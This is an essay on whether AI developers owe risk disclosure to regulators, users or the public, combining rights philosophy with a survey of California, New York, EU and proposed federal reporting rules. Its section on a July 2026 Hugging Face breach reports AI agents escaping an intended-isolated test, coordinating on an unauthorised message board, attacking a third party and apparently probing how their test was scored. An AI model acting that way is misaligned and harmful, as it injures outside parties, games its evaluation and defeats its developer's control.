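# To whom AI developers owe disclosure of risk: regulators, users or the public

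## What does it mean to owe someone a warning?

An AI developer discloses risk when it tells people outside the company what it knows about the dangers of its systems. Disclosure matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models may carry catastrophic risk, or risk of harm on a very large scale, and the companies hold much of the evidence about it. Governments, users, rival firms and the general public all have some reason to want that evidence, but for different purposes, and a company can tell one of them without telling the others. Anyone who thinks a developer must disclose a danger therefore also has to work out whom it must tell.

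### What developers know

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could report from its work on a model. The developer has the results of safety tests, including those by "red teams", people who attack a model on purpose to see what goes wrong. It has records of incidents and of near misses, where a harm could have happened but didn't. It may have evidence that a model can deceive people, break into computers or help with dangerous biology. It also knows where its safeguards failed or staff never put them in place, and which training runs are under way or planned. Outsiders can discover some of this by trying the model themselves, but only after it is released.

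A developer publishes some of what it knows in a system card, a document it writes itself to report a model's test results and known risks. Some of its knowledge also reaches safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. An institute can run its own tests if it gets access to the model.

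Kolt and colleagues also proposed that government bodies receive everything, while other developers and independent experts receive only the parts about risks, harms and safeguards. A suitable government body, they say, can keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Other developers qualify by contributing reports of their own. These are sensible criteria for choosing whom it is useful to tell, but they leave open whether anybody could complain, on their own behalf, that the company had kept them in ignorance. A patient whose hospital runs on faulty software may have a better complaint than a ministry does, even though the patient cannot secure a secret file or write a regulation.

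### Duties that point at someone

Philosophers call a duty *directed* when the person who has it owes it to someone in particular. For example, an employer owes the duty to pay wages to the employee who did the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines this relation using the system of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. A is then the *claimant*.

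Many duties are not owed to anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rich person who gives nothing to charity may well act wrongly, but does not owe the gift to any specific recipient. Someone who breaks a directed duty, one owed to a particular party, also wrongs that party, who can then normally expect an apology and compensation. *Directed Duties* (May, 2015) defines the party to whom an agent owes a duty as the party whom a violation would wrong.

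So a rough way to find the claimant is to ask who could forgive the breach. Julian Jonker, who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, develops the idea in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. If a husband breaks a promise to his wife, she is the right person to receive his apology, and a member of the public cannot forgive him in her place. Jonker extended the point to companies in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. When a firm's recklessness endangers people who live around its operations but are not its customers, he thinks their interests give the firm duties to the general public. He did not say how far such duties reach, which would depend on the company and the circumstances.

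Jonker also concedes that a moral culture can manage without the notion of directed duties. The Confucians of ancient China, he says, never talked about them. But whether a duty is directed has a practical consequence for disclosure. A developer with a directed duty to disclose AI risk does not get to choose whom to tell. If the duty is instead like the duty to give to charity, the developer may choose recipients much as a donor chooses causes, and those it passes over have no complaint of their own.

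Owing someone something and wronging them may be less closely linked than they are in May's definition. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicolas Cornell describes someone who overhears a lie, acts on it and comes to harm. The liar owed honesty to the person addressed, not to the eavesdropper, but Cornell holds that the liar wrongs the eavesdropper too. If he is right, a false reassurance in a system card could wrong people to whom the developer owed no report. The argument seems harder to apply to silence, because silence gives an eavesdropper nothing to rely on.

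### The doctor, the father and the child

A hospital infusion pump gives a four-year-old girl ten times the right dose of a drug. Her doctor discovers the error and tells her father.

The father is the *recipient*, the person the doctor tells. The girl is the *claimant*. It was her body and her treatment, and a doctor who hid the overdose would wrong her, even though she could not have followed the explanation. The *beneficiaries* are all the people who fare better because the doctor spoke. They include the girl and, if the father complains and the hospital checks its other pumps, a boy on another ward. The boy may have a claim to a safe pump, but he has no claim that the doctor talk to this girl's father.

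In simpler cases too, the person who benefits from a duty can be different from the person who has a right to its performance. In the standard example, given in Pomona College's teaching notes on a 1955 essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, X promises Y to look after Y's mother. Y has the right to have X keep the promise, although the mother receives the care.

The father plausibly has his own claim to the warning, alongside his daughter's. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* explains that, under the UK's Children Act 1989, those with parental responsibility hold the primary authority to make medical decisions for a child who lacks capacity, while practitioners must act in the child's best interests. The father cannot decide well about treatment if he does not know about the overdose. *Developing a new justification for assent*, a paper on children's part in medical decisions,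 similarly separates a researcher's obligation to the parents from the obligation to the child. The two are clearest when they conflict, as when the researcher thinks the child should have a part in the decision and the parents disagree. A single conversation with a parent can meet both obligations or only one.

Hospitals do not always tell families about errors. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that only 21% of respondents said they always told families about treatment errors. It also cites disclosure rates of 59% in France, for harmful errors, and 70% in Finland, but these are not comparable with the share of staff who always disclose. Respondents who preferred not to tell families thought the error had had no consequence for the infant, wanted to avoid trouble at work, or feared legal action. Only the first of these reasons concerns the infant. A newborn cannot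 ask about an error, so if the parents do not know about it, nobody is left to ask on the child's behalf.

### Interest and will

Philosophers have long argued over two main theories of why the girl, and not the boy on the other ward, is the claimant.

On the interest theory, the claimant is the person the duty protects. In the best-known version, from *The Nature of Rights* (Raz, 1988), someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. The girl qualifies easily. A company might also qualify, because Raz allows that "artificial persons" such as corporations can have rights.

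Raz adds that a right does not come with a closed list of duties, and that new circumstances can give an old right new duties. His example is the long-standing right to political participation, which in his view requires a government to publish its plans before it decides on them only in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies (he makes exceptions for such things as defence secrets). He thought this moral duty existed even though English law, when he wrote, contained no such legal duty. By the same reasoning, a strong enough interest in new circumstances could ground a claim to know about the dangers of an AI model, even without a promise or a statute.

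Raz's definition is hard to apply because people have many interests that do not give them rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you may care a great deal whether the lottery pays out on your spouse's winning ticket, but you have no right that it does. The word "sufficient" in the definition has to exclude such interests, but the definition includes no test for sufficiency. Sometimes the weightiest interest belongs to someone other than the right-holder. Raz grounds a journalist's right to protect sources in the public's interest in an independent press. Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to ground the right. Similarly, the main reason to tell a company about a fault in software it sells is the safety of the people who depend on the software.

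On the will theory, which Hart defended, the claimant is the person who can insist that a duty be performed or waive it. If X promises Y to look after Y's mother, Y can release X from the promise but the mother cannot, so Y is the claimant. The theory therefore excludes people who merely benefit from a duty, and it suits contracts, where the parties do release each other from duties.

The will theory deals badly with the girl's case. It gives rights only to people who can insist on a duty or waive it, which excludes infants and comatose adults. Hart accepted this result for babies. He thought we have duties not to mistreat them, but that speaking of their *rights* adds only confusion. Some will theorists have tried to let parents exercise the control on the child's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it is difficult to explain what "on behalf of" means here without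 circularity. If control is what makes someone a claimant, and the father has the control, it is hard to see why the right is still his daughter's.

A third family of theories focuses on who has standing to demand performance or to complain, and has the same problem with those who can do neither. May finds serious difficulties in all three approaches. Neither main theory can reliably settle a case alone, but each raises a useful question. One is whose interest explains why the duty exists, and the other is who could release the developer from it.

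The will theory and the interest theory give different answers about whether people who cannot demand a warning are owed one. Infants and people not yet born lack the capacity to demand it. An adult patient has the capacity, but she cannot insist on a warning about a danger she has never heard of. A will theorist can say that she still has a claim, since she has the power to insist or waive and secrecy merely stops her from using it. On that theory, the infant and the unborn person have no claim. An interest theorist can say that the infant and the adult both have claims, and that the unborn person does too if interests that do not exist yet can ground duties now. Even on the will theory, a developer might have a duty to take care for people who cannot demand it, and might act very wrongly in neglecting them, although the neglect would not be a wrong done to them.

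### When a duty is discharged

To *discharge* a duty is to end it by satisfying it. A duty also ends if the person to whom it is owed waives it. An adult patient can waive her doctor's duty to inform her by saying that she would rather not hear the details, but a four-year-old cannot.

The doctor could fail the girl by telling nobody or by telling the wrong party. Suppose the hospital's insurer gets a complete and accurate report on the day of the overdose. The insurer then knows everything her father would have learned, and the hospital can truthfully say that it disclosed the error, but the girl is no better off. Telling her father would have discharged the duty to her because he has the authority to decide for her and is bound to use it for her good. The insurer has neither that authority nor that obligation. Whether a government body that receives a report in confidence is more like the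 father or the insurer is disputable, both legally and morally.

The doctor could also tell the father too late, when the antidote no longer works, even if the words are exactly those he should have heard a week earlier. English health regulation makes timing part of the duty of candour. A provider must inform patients, or the people lawfully acting for them, "as soon as reasonably practicable" after it identifies a notifiable safety incident, as the law firm Blake Morgan's *University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust fined for breaching the duty of candour* explains. A late warning still lets the father arrange follow-up care and seek redress, but by then the hospital is repairing a breach and can no longer fulfil the original duty.

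### The hospital-software case

In a hypothetical case, four weeks before it plans to release a new model, a frontier developer finds that the model can exploit flaws in software that hospitals use and sometimes acts outside its instructions. Nobody outside the company knows either fact.

| Party | What connects them to the danger | Could they insist on a warning, or waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users | They will give the model work and rely on it to follow instructions | Yes, once they know there is something to ask about |
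| Makers of the hospital software | They can repair the flaws | Yes, on the same condition |
| Patients | An attack on a hospital could injure them | Most adults could; small children and unconscious patients could not |
| The developer's staff | They work with the model before anyone else does | Yes, though some of them may not know of the findings |
| The home government | It can test, regulate and warn | Yes |
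| Another country's public | Their hospitals may run the same software | Yes in principle, but their own government may have no hold on the developer |
| People living in 2060 | They will live with any lasting damage | Those alive today could; those not yet born could not |

The developer could tell any one of these seven parties without telling the others. It also partly determines when a warning is too late, because it sets the release date. If the software makers need six weeks for a repair, even a warning on the first day leaves hospitals exposed for two weeks after release, unless the developer delays the release.

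Neither theory rules out many of the parties in the table. All seven have some interest in the matter, and the will theory excludes only the unborn and patients who cannot speak for themselves. The parties differ in the *ground* of each possible duty, the moral reason it exists. A developer may owe its users a warning because it took their money and asked for their trust. That reason does not apply to a patient who has never heard of the developer. If the developer owes her a warning, the reason must be different, such as the danger its model exposes her to.

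## Who is told about AI risks today?

Legislators have already decided who must be told some of what frontier developers know. By late 2026 California and the European Union had reporting rules in force, and New York and Illinois had enacted laws similar to California's. Broadly, developers publish general documents about how they manage risk, mostly when they release a model. They report incidents to government offices, and the public does not see those reports.

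### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

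SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

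Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The framework mostly covers procedure, so readers learn how the company would test a model for dangerous abilities but not what any particular test found.

Developers report test results in a *transparency report*, which they must publish before or when they deploy a new model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, and developers may redact it on certain grounds.

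SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a developer that runs a powerful model only inside the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that, in general, a company has a reason to assess less if it has to report only what its risk assessments contain and no law sets a minimum for those assessments.

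An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), amendments removed the assessments from the public-disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that actually result in harm.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

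SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowing employees from California's public-records law. The Attorney General or Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions in state law confusing, because information about unreleased models may matter for national security and states often lack the expertise to act on it.

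From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A reader might learn how many incidents occurred and of what kind, but not which developers had them. The report need not cover internal-use summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

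Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. New York's shorter deadline therefore requires developers to report incidents sooner, but it doesn't require them to report more incidents.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to more models than California's SB 53. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 53 also requires model providers to give companies that build their own products on a model documentation of its capabilities and limits. SB 53 does not single out these companies. The Commission has been able to enforce these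 duties since 2 August 2026.

Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework. By the time they place a model on the market, they also send a Model Report, which describes the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose. They have two days to submit a first incident report after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health.

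Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) still permits sharing with authorities outside the EU that have made confidentiality agreements. The article gives ordinary Europeans no right to read a Model Report.

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it lets them leave out sensitive commercial information. California requires large developers to publish summaries for every new frontier model, whether or not this is necessary. Europeans can read the Californian documents online, so they may learn more through California's law than through their own.

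| Where | Information | Recipient | Public or confidential | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier AI framework | Everyone | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| California | Transparency report on a new model | Everyone | Public | By the time of deployment |
| California | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES | Confidential | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
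| California | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | Exempt from public-records law | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No duty to tell the public | 24 hours after discovery |
| California | Anonymised totals of incidents | Legislature and governor | No company names | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
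| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | State authorities | No duty to tell the public | 72 hours in New York, from January 2027 |
| EU | Model Report under the Code | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only where necessary | By the time of market release |
| EU | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | 2 to 15 days under the Code |

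These rules would do little for anyone in the hospital-software case during the four weeks before release. The developer has found a dangerous ability, but it has no incident to report because nothing has gone wrong yet. If it already uses the model internally and has assessed the danger as catastrophic, Cal OES might read about it in the next quarterly summary. The public would get a summary on release day, and the AI Office would have the Model Report by then. None of these laws would require the developer to tell the hospitals or the companies that could repair the hospitals' software.

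### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own to carry out tasks.) OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet, but they got out. Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI had built the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

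OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and it told the public the next day. Nobody had warned Hugging Face, which knew about the break-in before OpenAI did and learned who was responsible by 21 July at the latest.

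Hugging Face's customers also had reason to worry. After the company's first announcement, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data.

The public did not get a fuller account until OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after the company's discovery. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety research group Redwood published their own findings, so these outside investigators had learned the details before the public did. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. In July it had seemed that they were trying to steal the answers.

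### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the breach. Under the definition that the three states share, a critical safety incident has to be one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or the theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
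- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, with the 50-person or $1 billion threshold that this implies;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception of the developer by the model, under certain conditions.

The breach injured nobody, and the financial damage was limited, so only deception could have made it reportable.

Deception counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena also see a more innocent reading, in which the agents just used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Later news of a message board that OpenAI had not authorised slightly strengthens the case for deception,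 although an agent can use an unauthorised channel without misleading anyone about it.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the evaluation tested hacking skills on a specific task in an isolated environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably meets this condition.

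They think the hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Autonomous hacking skills raise the stakes of whatever an agent does, but so do most improvements in AI models. They consider an incident with no injuries and limited costs too remote from the mass harm the statute describes.

This last argument is open to challenge. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July breach looks like both, on a smaller scale. The deception category requires evidence of increased risk, so the absence of mass harm does not settle whether it applies. A cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report.

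California's officials took the narrower view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This is his office's reading of the law, which has less authority than a court ruling, but Cal OES receives the reports.

Arnold and Llerena's more general objection is that, under the current definition, a developer must decide whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, before it has any duty to report. Officials often cannot answer these questions without the details that incident reports are supposed to supply. Arnold and Llerena would prefer a lower threshold, which would cover unexpected events and security failures before anyone is harmed.

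A lower threshold would not by itself have helped Hugging Face. If SB 53 had clearly covered the breach, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to tell Cal OES. The report would have needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES could have passed the report to other officials, and the breach might have appeared, without names, in one of the yearly reports that start in 2027. SB 53 does not require the developer or Cal OES to notify the victim. Hugging Face and the public learned more, and sooner, from OpenAI's voluntary statement than the statute would have guaranteed them. But that statement depended on OpenAI's willingness to speak, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public by 16 July.

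The European Code fits the breach better because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches does not require injury. It is less clear how the Code applies to tests of a model not yet on the market. In any case, a report to the AI Office would be confidential, so the public could not rely on it to learn of the incident.

### The federal bill and the future of the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. The act would give the main role to a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

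The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. The July breach looks like a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, so OpenAI would have had to report by about 23 July.

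The bill would still keep incident reports confidential. Only staff with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who opted in to receive the reports could see them. Congress and the President would get anonymised totals each year from 2028. The public would learn more from the audit rules, which would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings. The public could be told later than under SB 53 about a model released to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, because the developer could send the transparency report to the Under Secretary and postpone publication until a wider release.

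The bill would also have displaced much of the state system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) says section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the section targets. Cal OES could then have ceased to be a recipient of risk disclosures.

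Trahan has since changed course. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that on 19 November she released a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the outline would expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had published no full text by the end of November. Democrats take control of the House in January.

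Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill also introduced on 23 July, would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. It would therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

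The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI legislation without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The White House also opposed a Utah bill that would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

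The dispute was still unresolved on 2 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one standard across all 50 states, while EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

If Trahan's revised bill keeps the July definition of an incident, the current state reporting rules may not count as "more protective". California allows 15 days to report an incident, while the federal bill would allow three, and all three states require injury in cases where the bill would not. The federal law could then override their incident rules, even though it is written to preserve stronger state rules, and a federal office would receive reports on more incidents than the states do now. The text introduced in July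 would still give a victim such as Hugging Face no right to be told.

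## Whom does each moral reason for disclosure pick out?

Hugging Face had no clear legal right to hear from OpenAI about the attack on its systems, but it may have had a moral one. Whether it did depends on why a developer should have to disclose anything. At least seven plausible reasons could support such a duty, and they give different people a claim to disclosure. In the hospital-software case, for example, a user and a patient would have different complaints.

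A claim on any of these grounds can be outweighed. Lani Watson (2018), in *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone who throws your phone into a river infringes your right to it, but violates that right only if they had no good reason, such as stopping you from phoning in a false bomb threat. Similarly, a developer that withholds the exact steps of an attack on hospital computers may infringe a patient's claim to information without violating it.

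### Imposing a risk

Oberdiek (2017) observes in *Imposing Risk* that the risks of modern life are largely imposed by people on other people, and therefore call for moral assessment. Nobody has to answer for a lightning strike, but a company that releases a model able to attack hospitals has imposed a risk on their patients, who can ask what entitled it to do so.

1. Each person has a right, which strong enough reasons can override, that others not expose them to risk.
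2. Anyone who exposes a person to a risk must therefore be able to justify it to that person.
3. A person who does not know about a risk can neither judge the justification nor protect herself.
4. So a developer that exposes people to a risk owes those people information about it.

The right in the opening premise comes from Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, who asks when somebody may override it. He rejects the usual answer in risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, because it lets one person's gain offset another's danger. For example, the neighbours of a polluting factory bear the whole health risk but get only a small share of the economic advantages. Hansson would allow the exposure only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person exposed. His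 essay does not discuss disclosure, so the steps from justification to information go beyond it, though not very far, since he already requires reasons for exposing this particular person and not just for accepting the risk in general.

The claimants are all the people the model endangers, wherever they live and whether or not they use it. They can claim disclosure before anyone gets hurt. The legal review site Jotwell, discussing an earlier article by Oberdiek, explains that if imposing a risk is wrong, it should not matter that the risk never led to an injury.

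This argument may rule out too much, because almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. Hansson points out that a strict right against risk would forbid driving in a town where other people live, and that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Ignoring very small probabilities does not solve the problem in a principled way. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's observation that a tradition on which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no natural place to put the cut-off.

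Hansson's rule about fair systems is a better reply. Motorists expose one another to similar risks and share the benefits of driving, so they don't have to notify each other individually. The hospital patients impose no matching risk on the developer, and they may gain little from its model. If a model's risks are slight and its benefits reach nearly everyone, the developer's position is closer to the motorist's. The claim to information is therefore strongest when the danger is serious or falls on a particular group.

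### Knowing what others cannot find out

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and many people feel that this alone obliges them to speak. The simplest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer knows about a danger.
2. Another person does not know about it and cannot find out.
3. So the developer owes that person the information.

A developer does not owe people information merely because they lack it and cannot find it out. A frontier developer knows the layout of its offices, the names of its server technicians and the results of many abandoned experiments. Nearly everyone else lacks this information and has no way to get it, but the developer does not owe it to them. Limiting the argument to dangers does not help much, because a developer that knows a stair in its building is loose has no duty to tell people who will never climb it.

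In one of Watson's examples, a doctor tests a woman for diabetes and learns her blood-sugar level. The woman has a claim to the result, but her neighbour, who also doesn't know it, has none. McGlynn (2023), in *Epistemic rights violations and epistemic injustice*, adds that a patient seems to have a right that the doctor *not* tell other people without her consent. So the doctor must tell the woman and, unless she consents, must not tell the neighbour. Ignorance cannot explain this difference, because neither of them knows the result.

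According to Watson, rights to know often, and perhaps always, derive from other moral rights. You have a right to know whether a cake contains peanuts because your life and health may depend on it, and what elected politicians do because democracy depends on it. Thomas Pogge (2005) gives a similar account on the website AskPhilosophers. He thinks a right to know typically presupposes a certain relation between the two parties and a strong need for the information or interest in it. In his example, a woman has a right to be told by her partner that he is HIV-positive. A stranger in another city knows just as little about the man's health, but has no relationship with him and is not at risk.

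Santoro and Manohar (2025), in *Liberty, secrecy, and the right of assessment*, tie knowledge to rights even more directly. They argue that anyone who has a right is entitled to as much available knowledge as possible about circumstances that may stop them enjoying it. They write about government secrecy, but the idea applies fairly easily to AI risk. A patient has a right not to be injured by others, and a model that can break into her hospital's computers is a circumstance that may stop her enjoying that right.

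A general right to information does not determine who should receive a disclosure. In *The Right to Know* (2021), Watson bases such rights on the value that people have simply as persons. McGlynn notes that this leaves open why one person might have a right to know something when another does not. The philosopher Walter Horn raises a related problem in his 3:16 AM review, *Lani Watson, The Right to Know*. Watson considers a woman who asks a friend whether her spouse is having an affair. If the friend has not promised to tell, Watson says, the woman may or may not have an enforceable right to an answer. Horn asks how anyone could decide this without estimating the benefits and harms of enforcing it. *Santa, socials, and secrets* (2025) also examines hard cases for Watson's theory and finds her framework compatible with contrasting transparency requirements for social media platforms, so a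 company that accepted the framework would still have to work out what to disclose and to whom.

The argument therefore needs another premise:

1. The developer knows about a danger.
2. Another person does not know about it and cannot reasonably find out.
3. The danger threatens something important to that person, and she depends on the developer's knowledge to protect it.
4. So the developer owes her the information.

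The added premise, about stakes and dependence, almost entirely determines who is picked out. Suppose two patients have never heard of the developer, and only one is in a hospital that runs the vulnerable software. They are equally ignorant, but only that patient has a claim on this ground. The premise about ignorance excludes people who already know about the flaw, such as an engineer who found it independently, but that still leaves several billion others.

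Parties with equal stakes can also differ in how much they depend on the developer. A large hospital group with its own security team may have as much to lose as a small rural clinic, but the clinic is less likely to discover the flaw or stop an attack. The political theorist Robert Goodin's account of vulnerability covers both stakes and dependence. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about his book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, quotes his view that people are vulnerable "to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats". A patient may be vulnerable to the developer with respect to attacks that its model makes possible, but not with respect to her hospital's old X-ray machine, however little she knows about X-rays.

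The blog post itself would set a stricter test, because it reserves *special* vulnerability for people who are actually under threat. On its view, a bystander has a special responsibility to rescue a child drowning in a lake, but none to warn a child walking quietly on the shore. If that were right, patients might have no claim until an attack had begun, when a warning would be nearly useless. But the child on the shore can see the lake. The patients are more like a child near a hidden drop that only one bystander knows about, and that bystander's silence would be much harder to defend.

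Now suppose the developer tells an expert regulator everything it knows, in confidence. The regulator now knows what the developer knows, but the patients know no more than before. If the developer owed the patients information because it knew things they could not find out, that reason still applies after the report.

The regulator's expertise does not remove it either. Hansson argues that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of a risk. Experts have made mistakes before, and it is not irrational to allow for another. A patient who hears only that officials have looked into the matter still has to wonder whether they understood it.

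The premise that rescued the argument also raises a serious objection, because a regulator can remove the stakes while leaving people ignorant. Moellendorf (2020) treats vulnerability as a relation between a person, a bad outcome and the factors that could bring it about, so weakening one of those factors makes the person less vulnerable. If the regulator gets the software repaired before the model's release, the patient is safer although nobody has told her anything, and it is not obvious that she has lost much by not being told.

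The reply is that the regulator protected the patient by getting the software repaired, and reading the report was only a first step. If the regulator had read the report and merely filed it, she would have been as vulnerable and uninformed as before, and she can't tell which kind of regulator she has. *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* argues that secrecy that interferes with someone's rights can be legitimate when that person can assess the circumstances, if necessary afterwards. In the hospital case, this would let a regulator keep the flaw quiet during repairs, provided that patients could later learn about the danger and what officials did about it. The objection does show that unequal knowledge doesn't entitle patients to every detail at once, but not that the developer's confidential report fulfilled any duty to them.

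### Being able to prevent harm

If the developer cancels its release, it no longer exposes patients to the risk that its model creates. The flaws in the hospital software are still there, though, and somebody else may find them. The developer can still prevent that harm:

1. Serious harm threatens some people.
2. The developer can help to prevent it by giving a warning, at modest cost to itself.
3. Anyone with a special ability to prevent serious harm owes it to the threatened people to use that ability.
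4. So the developer owes it to those people to warn whoever can prevent the harm.

According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, Goodin thinks the crucial factor in giving *you* the duty is "your special ability to help". In the post's example, a passenger stops breathing on an aeroplane, and the duty to resuscitate him falls more heavily on someone trained to do it than on an untrained philosopher. The helper doesn't have to agree to the duty in advance. A related post, *The Stranger Ethic*, notes that the Good Samaritan helps an injured stranger without having agreed beforehand to do so.

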